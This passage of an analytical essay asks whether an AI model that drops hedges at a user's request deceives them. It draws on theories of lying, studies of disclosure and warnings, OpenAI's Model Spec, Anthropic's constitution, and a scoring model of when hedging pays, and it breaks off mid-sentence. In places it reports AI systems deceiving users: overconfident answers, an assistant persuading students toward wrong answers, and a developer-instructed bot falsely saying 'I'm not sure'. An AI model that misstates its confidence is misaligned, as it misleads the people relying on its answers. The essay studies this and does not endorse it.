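2. A user who asks for no hedges knows that the assistant's wording no longer shows how confident it is.
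3. So hedge-free answers do not deceive that user.

The argument mixes two separate defences, that the user agreed to the wording and that the user knows how to read it and so forms no false belief.

### Agreeing to be deceived

Some definitions of lying make the listener's agreement relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) cites one that requires lying to happen "without forewarning". It also describes Hugo Grotius's view that a lie violates the listener's right to judge freely. He thought listeners could give up that right, so nobody could lie to a person who had given "express Consent" to hear untruths.

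Other definitions leave agreement out. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as "intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs". Agreeing to be deceived is also an issue in medical research, because some studies of the placebo effect work only if patients are wrong about what they are taking. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, proposed telling people before they enrol that the study will involve deception. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, call this "authorized deception" and hold that researchers must still explain the truth afterwards.

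If a patient agrees to be misled about a pill and then believes that a sugar pill is a painkiller, someone has caused a false belief on purpose. The agreement may make this acceptable, but it still seems right to call it deception.

Premise 1 is therefore doubtful, but the argument doesn't need it. If users really know that flat wording shows nothing about confidence, they won't form a false belief about how sure the assistant is, so there is no deception on Carson's definition either. The argument then depends entirely on premise 2.

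### Novels, debates and best guesses

Novelists don't deceive their readers, because they don't intend anyone to believe the story. A debater assigned a side by lot can call a policy "certainly" disastrous without misleading the audience, who know that debaters are expected to sound certain. Carson makes a similar point about hardened negotiators, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When each expects the other to misstate their limits, a negotiator who says "That is the highest I can go" isn't guaranteeing that it's true, and so isn't lying.

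In all these cases, both sides understand that confident words don't have their usual meaning. But readers don't rely on a novel to decide whether to replace a timing belt. The car's owner wants to believe the assistant's answer and act on it while ignoring only its confident tone, which is harder to do.

A closer comparison is a client who asks a financial adviser, "Will rates fall this year? Just your best guess." If the adviser says "Yes", the client has no reason to think the adviser is sure, because the client asked only for a guess. Likewise, an assistant that is asked for its best guess can honestly answer "A chain" when it is 70% confident.

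A request for "no hedging" is less clear than a request for a "best guess". A user who only wants less filler still expects to hear about serious doubts, and will take an unhedged answer to mean that there are none. In that case, the request makes the unhedged answer more misleading.

A developer could prevent this by explaining the setting. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* suggests that researchers tell participants which part of a study may involve deception, such as how effective a pill is, and promise honesty about the rest. A hedging switch could carry a similar note: "Answers will sound equally sure no matter how confident the assistant is. Their content won't change." A user who has read and understood the note is in much the same position as the adviser's client.

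### Knowing that some answers are shaky, but not which

Even that user has lost something. They know that some of the answers are doubtful, but can't tell which.

Suppose a driving school asks about ten used cars, each with the same costs as the owner's car. The assistant is 70% sure of "chain" for five and 99% sure for the other five. Checking a service schedule takes $20 worth of time and always settles the question. Skipping the belt job without checking has an expected loss per car of $240 at 70% confidence and $8 at 99%.

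| What the school reads, and how | Cars it checks | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges on the five doubtful answers | 5 | $140 |
| Flat answers, which it knows say nothing about confidence | 10 | $200 |
| Flat answers, each taken as 98% certain | 0 | $1,240 |

A school that understands the setting pays an extra $60 because it has to check every car, while one that misunderstands it pays an extra $1,100.

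The usual reply to this objection is that lacking information isn't the same as holding a false belief. That works for the school in the second row, which knows exactly what information it lacks. Jennifer Lackey argues that concealing information can itself be deceptive, but the assistant is hardly concealing its confidence if the user asked it to leave that out and can still ask for it.

### Whether knowing is enough

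People can know that a confident tone means nothing and still be swayed by it. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that let participants choose confident wording and then measured what they believed. The closest match may be *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), which is about adjustable AI personalities in general. The relevant evidence comes instead from people who received a warning they hadn't asked for.

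Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people discount advice enough when they know the adviser is biased. In the experiment, 147 students either estimated the value of coins in a jar or advised someone who did. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, while advisers could examine it closely. Estimators earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more if the estimate was accurate, but others earned more if it was too high. For some of the estimators with a biased adviser, a note in large bold type under the advice revealed how the adviser was paid. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

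| Adviser's incentive | Advice | Estimate | Size of error | Estimator's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made biased advisers exaggerate more. Estimators who knew about the bias discounted the advice they received more heavily, but not enough. That advice was almost $8 higher than the advice from unbiased advisers, and they discounted it by only about $4 more. They made significantly larger errors than estimators who knew nothing of the bias. They also earned less, though that difference just missed statistical significance.

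The jars held $18.16 on average, so the estimates in the last row were almost perfect on average, although they were further off for individual jars. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them closer to the truth. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices from detailed information. This time estimators corrected significantly for the disclosed bias, which made them more accurate. But advisers again exaggerated more when they had to disclose, and Cain reports similar effects on pay.

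*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why disclosure makes advisers exaggerate: they expect listeners to discount the advice and try to make up for it, and they feel less guilty because the listener has been warned. An assistant with a fixed style of wording has neither reaction, although its developer might feel less pressure to fix overconfidence once users have chosen to turn hedging off. The finding that listeners don't discount the advice enough is more relevant to assistants.

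Other warnings have had even less effect. In an experiment by Cain and Don Moore, 112 students estimated quantities such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the figures, and the warnings made no significant difference. Miller and colleagues describe a study in which 68 psychology students judged responsibility in a rape case after being told the verdict, which was false for some of them. Warning them beforehand that they might be "purposefully misinformed" had no detectable effect on their judgements. But the sample was small, and psychology students may expect researchers to mislead them anyway.

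Jones and colleagues also warned the students in their study. The consent form mentioned deception, and the instructions said that the assistant "may not always be correct" and asked students to think critically. In the second experiment, 128 students never learned whether the assistant was right. In the last conversation, it persuaded 90% of the students if it had been right in all the earlier ones, and 89% if it had been wrong in all of them. Students did say that the assistant that had been wrong made more errors, so some of them seem to have sensed the problem without acting on it.

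Every group got the warning, so it may have helped a little without the comparison showing it. Each student was also, again, very unsure about the last question. In a later experiment, the assistant argued against answers that students had got right and were 95% sure of. It changed the minds of 42% of them in conversation, but only 17% when it just stated that the other answer was correct. A short, flat answer may therefore be less dangerous than a long, persuasive one, which supports users' requests for brevity.

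Experience with AI doesn't seem to protect people from overreliance either. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who used AI at least once a week had an overreliance rate of 29.9%, compared with 28.9% for people who used it about once a month.

### Warnings before the conversation and warnings inside it

A saved setting works like a notice that people read once, before they start. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues) tested notices of that kind alongside repeated reminders. In a 2024 experiment, 199 students on a university database course answered a difficult question on their own, then revised their answers with help from a GPT-4 tutor. Before using the tutor, a third saw its full instructions, a third saw a summary of its goals and limits, and a third read an unrelated text. Separately, half of the students had a tutor that ended each response with a reminder to check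 its accuracy.

The tutor often gave poor advice. On average, students lost 0.10 of a mark out of 1 by revising their answers, while their confidence rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. The notices at the start made no difference to students' scores, although students who saw the full instructions gained less confidence than those who read the unrelated text. Students who got the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for those who did not.

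Bo and colleagues conclude that reminders improved performance, which slightly overstates a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The study also doesn't cleanly compare early and late warnings, because the notices described the tutor's purpose and only the reminders were about its reliability. Still, the result fits the suspicion that a warning helps more next to the answer than on an earlier screen. Bo and colleagues add that the effect of reminders may wear off.

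*The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 people, who thought worse of advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest, even when they could see that the advice was good. A permanent reminder that hedging is off might similarly make users distrust a reliable assistant.

These studies don't refute premise 2, since someone who deliberately turned hedging off may understand it better than a student who skimmed a consent form. But they make it risky for a company to assume that users who know about the setting will adjust for it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure works. They argue that it works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A user who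 gets an unhedged answer about an engine has no such clue.

### The argument from autonomy

Some users will misjudge flat answers, but it doesn't follow that a company should refuse to give them. The argument for letting users decide can be put like this:

1. Competent adults are entitled to choose how they receive information for their own decisions, if they understand the choice and the risk is mainly theirs.
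2. Turning off hedges can be such a choice.
3. So a company that refuses for the user's own good is being paternalistic, and wrongs the user.

Users know things about their situation that an assistant doesn't. A mechanic about to open an engine will soon see whether it has a belt or a chain, and only wants to know which parts to order. An anxious person may reread every "possibly" and be unable to act. Someone listening while driving may lose track of the answer among the qualifications. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) found that people liked an assistant's follow-up questions when they were exploring a topic, but disliked them when they wanted a quick recommendation. When the same behaviour helps one person and irritates another, each is usually the best judge of whether they want it.

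Clarke argues in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* that some people can rationally and autonomously choose to take part in research that deceives them, for the benefit of science and without knowing what the deception will be. Turning off hedging is a much less weighty choice, because the user knows exactly what will change, expects to benefit personally and can reverse the decision in one sentence. If Clarke is right about research, a competent adult can presumably make this choice too.

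Finally, users who find hedges useless are largely right, because most models' hedges are only weakly linked to the models' confidence. A company that forced hedges on its users also wouldn't be neutral, since hedges protect it from blame.

This is a strong argument, and the evidence about warnings doesn't defeat it, because people are entitled to make choices that turn out badly. But its first premise limits it in two ways. Users have to understand what they are giving up, which means a company that offers the setting has to explain this to them, and they can accept risks only for themselves.

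The argument also doesn't excuse a developer who imposes the confident tone. Suppose a car-parts shop instructs its assistant never to sound unsure. Customers who ask about an engine haven't agreed to this and have no reason to read "chain" as a guess. Grotius allowed for "tacit Consent" when a falsehood benefits the listener, as when someone comforts a sick friend. The shop has a weaker claim to such consent, even if its customers like quick answers, because it could easily tell them about the instruction or ask whether they agree, and it profits if they confidently buy the wrong part.

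### Four cases

**A single request.** Suppose a user types "No hedging. Belt or chain?" The person who reads the answer is the one who made the request seconds earlier. "A chain" is honest if the user wants a best guess, but the assistant can't always tell whether they do. "Best guess: a chain" adds two words and is honest either way.

If the owner objects even to that, the assistant can give the flat answer and add an instruction: "The engine has a timing chain. Check the service schedule before you skip the belt job." Neither sentence contains a hedge, but the owner learns that the answer is worth checking.

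The owner turned off hedging in March for a pub quiz, and the setting still applies when they ask about the car in September. They agreed to unhedged answers, but premise 2 is about what they know now. If they have forgotten the setting, they may read "The engine has a timing chain" as any other customer would and form the same false belief. Their agreement also arguably covered only the quiz, where a wrong answer lost them a point.

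The owner bears some responsibility for a setting they chose. But the company's software records that the setting is on and when it was chosen, while the owner may not be thinking about it, so the company can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee the misunderstanding. A reminder when the conversation turns to a subject where a mistake could have serious consequences would make the owner aware of the setting again without overriding their choice. The owner would also be less likely to stop noticing it than a label under every answer.

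The owner decides to sell the car and pastes "The engine has a timing chain" into the advertisement. The buyer never asked for unhedged answers and doesn't know that an assistant wrote the sentence. No version of the consent argument applies to the buyer, who now faces the $240 expected loss.

It is less clear who misled the buyers. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can lie only to those they are addressing, and the assistant was addressing the owner. The owner takes responsibility for the sentence by repeating it as fact, especially if they remember that it was a guess. But according to the encyclopedia, a person can also lie to a general audience, for example in a magazine advertisement. If the owner had asked the assistant to write the advertisement, the buyers would have been the intended readers. The owner can't waive the buyers' interest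 in knowing about the doubt, so the assistant should either mention the doubt or leave the claim out.

If the owner reads the flat answer and asks "Are you sure?", an assistant that is 70% sure must not say "Yes", whichever view of lying or consent one accepts. The owner could at most have inferred the assistant's confidence from the tone of the flat answer, but "Yes, I'm sure" would be a false statement about that confidence. The flat answer about the engine was not a lie under Marsili's test, but this reply would be one if the assistant gave it knowingly. Philosophers who deny that assistants can assert anything can still blame a company that designs an assistant to reply this way.

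The owner's consent doesn't justify a false report of the assistant's confidence either, because the owner agreed only to answers without hedges. Even if the earlier request had covered false reports, the new question about confidence would withdraw that consent. Respect for the owner's autonomy also favors an honest answer, because the owner is now asking for the information. The only exception is a question that isn't sincere, as when the user has asked the assistant to play a cocky mechanic and is speaking to the character.

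A truthful reply also complies with the request for no hedging. "No, about 70%" contains no filler, and the figure answers the question. The assistant should use an estimate it made before writing the flat answer, since models tend to be overconfident when they judge answers presented as their own. The reply works like the debriefing a research participant gets at the end of a study, except that a user who has turned hedging off has to think to ask for it.

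## What developers' published rules say about uncertainty

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave. The first version appeared in 2024, and OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Express uncertainty" among the Spec's default behaviours. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully meet the Spec.

### Which instruction wins

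OpenAI assigns a level of authority to every rule in the Spec and to every instruction from a developer or user. When two conflict, the higher level wins. A developer here is a business that builds its own product on OpenAI's models, such as a car-parts shop with a chat assistant. The version that OpenAI (2025) released on 27 October has five levels:

| Level of the rule | Who can override it |
|---|---|
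| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | Developers, by explicit instruction |
| User | Users or developers, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Users or developers, explicitly or by implication |

OpenAI prefers to write its rules as guidelines wherever it can, partly to avoid being paternalistic. Users can override a guideline implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

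OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes the spec's two lowest levels, user-level defaults and guidelines. Tone and style are guidelines, so they can shift with context. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user who wants the model to depart from them has to say so.

### Where the 2025 rules put hedging

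OpenAI's October 2025 Spec made "Express uncertainty" a guideline, which put hedging on the same level as tone. A user could have overridden it by consistently writing short, impatient messages, without mentioning hedging. If that had been the only relevant rule, OpenAI would have been treating confidence as a matter of style.

But two user-level rules, which a user's impatient tone couldn't override, also required the model to disclose doubt. "Do not lie" covered lies of omission, which OpenAI defined as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The same rule required the model to be forthright about its confidence. Under a separate rule on avoiding errors, a model that wasn't confident enough had to look for more information, hedge its answer or explain that it couldn't answer confidently.

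It is less clear whether "no hedging" is explicit enough to override them, since it mentions hedges but not lying. One of OpenAI's examples suggests a narrow reading. A developer tells the model never to use the word "delve", and a user then asks whether it is allowed to. The model should admit that it isn't, because the developer banned the word but didn't ask the model to lie about the ban. By the same reasoning, a user who bans "probably" hasn't asked the model to answer "Are you sure?" falsely.

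Whether the rules allow the flat answer "The engine has a timing chain" is less clear. It leaves out a doubt that matters to the owner, but the owner asked the assistant to leave out such doubts. If the owner clearly meant to include doubts like this one, the instruction seems explicit enough to permit the omission, much as consent can remove the deception. If the owner only wanted less filler, the rule against lies of omission still applies.

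OpenAI also makes an exception when nobody expects the truth, such as when a user wants made-up statistics for a satirical article. The exception does not apply here, because the owner wants to know what is in the engine.

Developers have more power than users. In another of OpenAI's examples, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to keep that secret. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, OpenAI counts "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as a correct response. The developer has told Fred in its instructions what it runs on, so the "I'm not sure" is false. A developer can therefore make a model hedge dishonestly, and presumably also make it sound more certain than it should. OpenAI adds that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies, but it would have to catch the developer afterwards.

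If a car-parts shop explicitly told its assistant to claim certainty, the assistant would therefore follow that instruction even if a customer asked for honest odds. If the shop said only "never sound unsure", the "delve" example suggests that the assistant should still answer truthfully when a customer asks how sure it is.

OpenAI promised that customization and personalization in its own products would never override any principle above the guideline level. A "confident" setting in ChatGPT could therefore switch off "Express uncertainty" but not "Do not lie". This seems to conflict with the rule that users can explicitly override user-level defaults, since a saved instruction is both explicit and a form of customization. OpenAI may have meant the promise to restrict only the settings it offers, not the instructions users write themselves. In that case, a user who typed "State your best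 guess as fact" would have more control than one who picked "confident" from a menu.

### When to hedge, and in what words

OpenAI's rule of thumb was to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The model was also supposed to consider how uncertain it was and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

This works well in the timing belt example. The earlier figures imply that the owner should check the service schedule unless the answer "chain" is more than 97.5% likely to be right. An assistant that is 70% sure should therefore mention its doubt, but one that is 99% sure doesn't need to. Someone who is just curious about engines has no decision to make, so the assistant can leave the doubt out.

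The words "or should" extend the rule to people who ignore hedges. If the owner would skip the job whatever the assistant said, a hedge wouldn't influence them, but it should. This makes the rule more protective and requires the model to judge what ought to change someone's mind.

OpenAI then ranked the possible outcomes:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

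The ranking supports neither hedging every answer nor sounding sure of every answer. Hedging makes a right answer slightly worse and a wrong answer slightly better, and a confident error is the worst outcome. Because the ranking doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before, a model can't use it to work out how confident it has to be before it drops the hedge.

OpenAI's ranking also puts a hedged wrong answer below no answer, whereas Yona, Geva and Matias would treat it as a hypothesis worth offering. Their simulation left 59 questions unanswered. Under OpenAI's ranking, hedged answers would be better than no answer for 39 of those questions and worse for 20. We can't tell from the ranking whether the 39 improvements outweigh the 20 worse results, because it orders outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another.

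OpenAI warned that the ranking was not a reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, and said it wanted the model to become more certain by reasoning further or using tools. That is good advice for the timing belt question, because an assistant that can search the web may be able to find the manufacturer's service schedule and answer without hedging.

The examples show how strictly OpenAI meant the model to apply the guideline. Several concern MD5 hashes, which are 32-character codes calculated from text. The hash of "hello" appears on many web pages, so a model may have memorised it, but it would normally need a tool to calculate the hash of "gremlin".

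| Question | Response | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of "hello" | The right hash, stated flatly | Compliant |
| Hash of "hello" | The right hash, after "If I remember correctly" | Minor issues |
| Hash of "gremlin" | "I'm not sure", with advice to use a tool | Compliant |
| Hash of "gremlin" | A wrong hash, after "I believe" | Violation |
| Hash of "gremlin" | A wrong hash, stated flatly | Worse violation |

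OpenAI also judged answers to a question about why one company wanted to buy another. It counted "Well, I'm not really sure, and it's hard to say" as a violation, along with a reply that stated the motive as fact. The compliant answer separated what reports suggested from what was only possible, and noted that neither company had confirmed anything. Users who complain about hedging would probably have preferred this answer to the vague one.

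Confident wording could also break OpenAI's rules, which did not allow white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, and OpenAI classed the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a white lie.

OpenAI's default wording is easier to criticise. OpenAI suggested "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" for a guess with a decent chance of being wrong, and told the model not to give percentages unless asked. Readers disagree about how much doubt such phrases express, and people in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments rated "I am not sure, but I think" less favourably than a stated percentage. But models' percentages are unstable, so OpenAI had some reason to be wary of them.

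OpenAI's rules were less strict about ranges for quantities than about ranges for confidence. Asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, the model could say "over 100" or "100-150", but "127" was a violation because it was falsely precise. OpenAI could have also allowed ranges for confidence, such as "60–80% sure". Under the rules as written, a user who disliked vague words could still ask for percentages, and the model could give them without hiding any doubt.

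### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and the other four values are minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance and now lets style adapt to what people prefer.

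The effect on hedging depends on which of these changes applies. The revision makes expressing uncertainty more prominent if OpenAI regards it as part of honesty, but if OpenAI regards hedging as style, the model should now follow the user's taste. OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions changes to "some behavioral defaults", but neither the note nor the news coverage specifies whether "Express uncertainty" is still a guideline.

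The rules about overriding seem to have changed little. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked from a comparison of the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". Users must still be explicit to override user-level principles, and guidelines are still weak defaults. Mowshowitz also found no change to the red-line principles, which contain the promise about customization. OpenAI's own tone settings therefore still shouldn't override its rules on honesty, wherever the advice on hedging now appears.

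According to Mowshowitz, the new guidance says the model should use what it knows of a user's history without overgeneralising from it. This is relevant to a saved request for no hedging, because the model would be overgeneralising if it applied a setting chosen for a pub quiz in March to a question about a timing belt in September.

OpenAI also wants the model to consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences", and to raise such things when appropriate. But the model must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. Mowshowitz puts it more bluntly, saying the model should warn people who are being idiots and then let them carry on. In the car example, this means telling the owner once that the answer is uncertain and that a mistake could be expensive, then giving flat answers if the owner still wants them.

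The revised rule on objectivity lets users ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model shouldn't infer such a request merely from a guess about what they want to hear. It would be strange to let it infer a wish for false certainty from equally weak evidence.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. A difficult case worth adding would be a user who has asked for no hedging and then asks a question with $4,000 at stake.

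### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Microsoft released a similar document in September 2026, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model, Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution lists calibration as one of several parts of honesty. It says Claude should fit its uncertainty to the evidence, acknowledge that uncertainty when relevant, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Researchers call the last of these faithful uncertainty, and it rules out both needless hedging and false certainty.

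The constitution has a short list of hard constraints, which Claude must follow whatever anyone tells it. Honesty isn't on the list, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like a hard constraint and doesn't allow even white lies. This is stricter than OpenAI's user-level rule, which an explicit instruction can override. For example, Anthropic lets a business keep quiet about which model its product uses, but Claude may only decline to answer and must not deny being Claude. Claude also can't say "I'm not sure", because that would be a false statement about what it knows.

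The constitution applies these standards to sincere assertions, in which Claude claims in its own voice that something is true. They don't apply to performative assertions, such as those in a persuasive essay or a role-play, which both sides know aren't Claude's own view. "Definitely a chain, mate" is performative if the user has asked Claude to play a cocky mechanic, but an answer to a real question from the used car's owner is sincere.

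Anthropic lets users adjust some behaviour, such as by asking for profanity or blunt, harsh feedback. A request for no hedging is similar to a request for bluntness, and Claude can satisfy most of it by cutting filler and disclaimers. Stating a 70% guess as fact is harder to justify, because a reader may think Claude is more confident than it is. One could argue that a user who fully understands the setting isn't misled, because the confident tone is only performative. An assistant following Anthropic's rules would still have good reason to prefer "Best guess: a chain", which is nearly as short and doesn't depend on that argument.

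### Tone settings in ChatGPT

As of January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a menu where ChatGPT users can choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. Warmth and emoji use have little to do with confidence, although a brisk style might drop some hedges. Users can also put a standing request for no hedging in their custom instructions.

OpenAI has also changed the amount of hedging for everyone at once. In March 2026, citing user feedback, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a fast model in ChatGPT, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Cutting both caveats and overly declarative phrasing makes sense if the model had been hedging reliable answers and stating unreliable ones too firmly. But users can't tell from OpenAI's note which caveats were removed, and they didn't choose the change themselves.

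### How closely models follow the rules

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. They used 596 short test conversations covering 225 of the Spec's clauses, each with a note on what would count as compliance. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a median of 6 or 7 as compliant.

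| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Even the best model failed on about 66 of the 596 conversations. The improvement since GPT-4o is large, though Guo and Wolfe point out that part of it comes from testing older models against newer rules. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is about 12 conversations and could easily be due to chance.

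GPT-5 Thinking graded every model, including itself, and gave itself the highest score. The researchers checked the compliance notes against human judgements of sample responses, which makes large errors less likely. But a grader that favoured confident wording, as the models in the job-interview test did, would judge poorly whether another model hedges enough.

Guo and Wolfe say the absolute scores shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in practice. They found improvements in honesty and transparency, but their published comparison covers only broad sections of the Spec, with no separate score for expressing uncertainty. Such a score would mean little anyway, because there were fewer than three conversations per clause on average. The conversations are also simple and everyday, with no attempt to trick the model.

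*SpecEval* (2025) is an outside test of 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave. It found inconsistencies of up to 20%. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke a rule requiring it to be "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement. Such guarantees express unjustified confidence, which is close to what worries critics of hedge-free answers.

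A model can have high overall compliance with the Spec and still hedge poorly. Both versions of GPT-5 complied more than 80% of the time, but GPT-5 scored only 0.61 for faithfulness in Liu and colleagues' tests. OpenAI's grader received only the conversation, the Spec and the note on compliance, so it had no measure of the model's internal confidence. It therefore could not distinguish a lucky guess stated flatly from a correct answer given with high internal confidence.

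## Whether matching words to confidence should be fixed or adjustable

A developer has to decide what its assistant will do when it is 70% sure of an answer and the user has asked for no hedging. It could treat hedging as style and obey completely. It could instead treat the match between words and confidence as part of honesty, which no instruction can switch off. There are also two compromises. The assistant could always convey its doubt but let the user choose the form and place, or it could drop hedges on request except where a mistake would be serious. The owner of the used car would get a different answer under each policy:

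| Policy | What the owner reads after asking for no hedging |
|---|---|
| Hedging is style and fully adjustable | "The engine has a timing chain." |
| Matching words to confidence is part of honesty and fixed | "Probably a timing chain." |
| The information is fixed, but its form and place are adjustable | "The engine has a timing chain." Below it, in small type: "70% likely to be right" |
| Hedging is adjustable except above a level of risk | "Probably a timing chain." In a pub quiz, the same user would read the flat sentence. |

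### Arguments for and against each policy

The best argument for treating hedging as a matter of style is user autonomy. OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions "even when some people might disagree with the result", because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. By that reasoning, an adult who finds "probably" useless should be able to tell the assistant to leave it out.

The main problem with this policy is that a setting can outlast the situation the user chose it for. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants could remember how people like to be helped. They simulated four users, each with 99 sessions over four months. Some of the users' preferences differed between work and personal life, and some changed over time. Memory systems that searched past conversations did no better than no memory at all. A system that stored its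 memory in files chose the right behaviour more often, but it also applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong. An assistant with that fault could apply a setting to a question about a timing belt even if the user had limited it to pub quizzes.

One argument for a fixed rule is that many people rely on the same few assistants. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's argument that honesty matters even more for Claude than for people, because people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as AIs become more capable and influential. A fixed rule would also give unhedged statements a stable meaning. If every user can change how much confidence "The engine has a timing chain" implies, anyone who reads the sentence in an email or an advertisement has to guess which setting produced it.

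This argument is good support for a fixed rule about honesty, but weaker support for a fixed rule about hedges. A flat answer doesn't mislead a user who asked for a best guess and knows they are getting one, so requiring "probably" doesn't make them better informed. Current models also hedge too unreliably for the rule to work as intended. If a model writes "probably" almost regardless of its confidence, requiring the word does very little to protect users.

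Requiring assistants to give their confidence, but letting users choose how it appears, avoids much of this conflict. Most complaints about hedging are about clutter and a timid tone, and a confidence figure below the answer avoids both. It would also have saved the driving school in the earlier example from checking all ten cars, because the school would have known which five were doubtful. But a developer could easily comply in name only, by hiding the figure behind three taps and claiming that the information was still there. And if the figure stays in view, some users will see it as the hedge they asked to remove.

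The argument for an exception based on risk is that flat wording does most of its harm in a small share of conversations. A wrong answer in a quiz loses a point, so letting users remove hedges there does little harm, while a warning about the belt could save the owner hundreds of dollars. But somebody has to judge the risk, which is difficult because "Belt or chain?" is the same question whether it comes from the owner or from someone who is just curious.

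### What a ban on hedges costs

Putting numbers on OpenAI's 2025 ranking of outcomes shows how a ban on hedges changes the best choice. The numbers here are purely illustrative:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 |
| Confident wrong answer | −3 |

If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected scores are:

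flat statement: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

hedged answer: 0.8p − (1 − p) = 1.8p − 1

The flat statement beats the hedge when 4p − 3 is greater than 1.8p − 1, which means p is above about 91%. The hedge beats silence when 1.8p is greater than 1, which means p is above about 56%. So the assistant should answer flatly above 91%, hedge between 56% and 91%, and decline to answer below 56%. If the user bans hedges, the assistant should answer flatly only when 4p is greater than 3, which means p is above 75%, and otherwise decline to answer.

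| Confidence | Flat statement | Hedged answer | Best choice | Best choice without hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −0.10 | No answer | No answer |
| 60% | −0.60 | 0.08 | Hedge | No answer |
| 70% | −0.20 | 0.26 | Hedge | No answer |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.44 | Hedge | Flat statement |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.71 | Flat statement | Flat statement |

With hedging banned, the assistant would not answer the timing-belt question, because it is only 70% confident. Someone who bans hedges probably hopes for more direct answers, but under these scores an assistant acting in their interest would give fewer answers. The ban lowers the score most at exactly 75% confidence, where a hedged answer would have scored 0.35, while an unhedged answer or no answer scores zero.

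A user who hates hedges might object that 0.8 is too high a value for a hedged right answer. If it is worth only 0.5 to them, the range in which hedging is best shrinks to between 67% and 80%. The range disappears only if a hedged right answer is worth a third of a confident one or less. Few people who need to know what is in an engine would value an answer that much less because it included the word "probably".

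Lower stakes have a much larger effect. Suppose the question comes up in a quiz, where a hedged wrong answer scores −0.8 and a confident wrong one −1. The flat statement now has an expected score of 2p − 1, and the hedge has 0.8 × (2p − 1). The flat statement is therefore best whenever p is above 50%, and hedging is never best. At 70% confidence, a flat statement about the engine is right for the quiz player but wrong for the owner.

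In general, a flat statement beats a hedge when:

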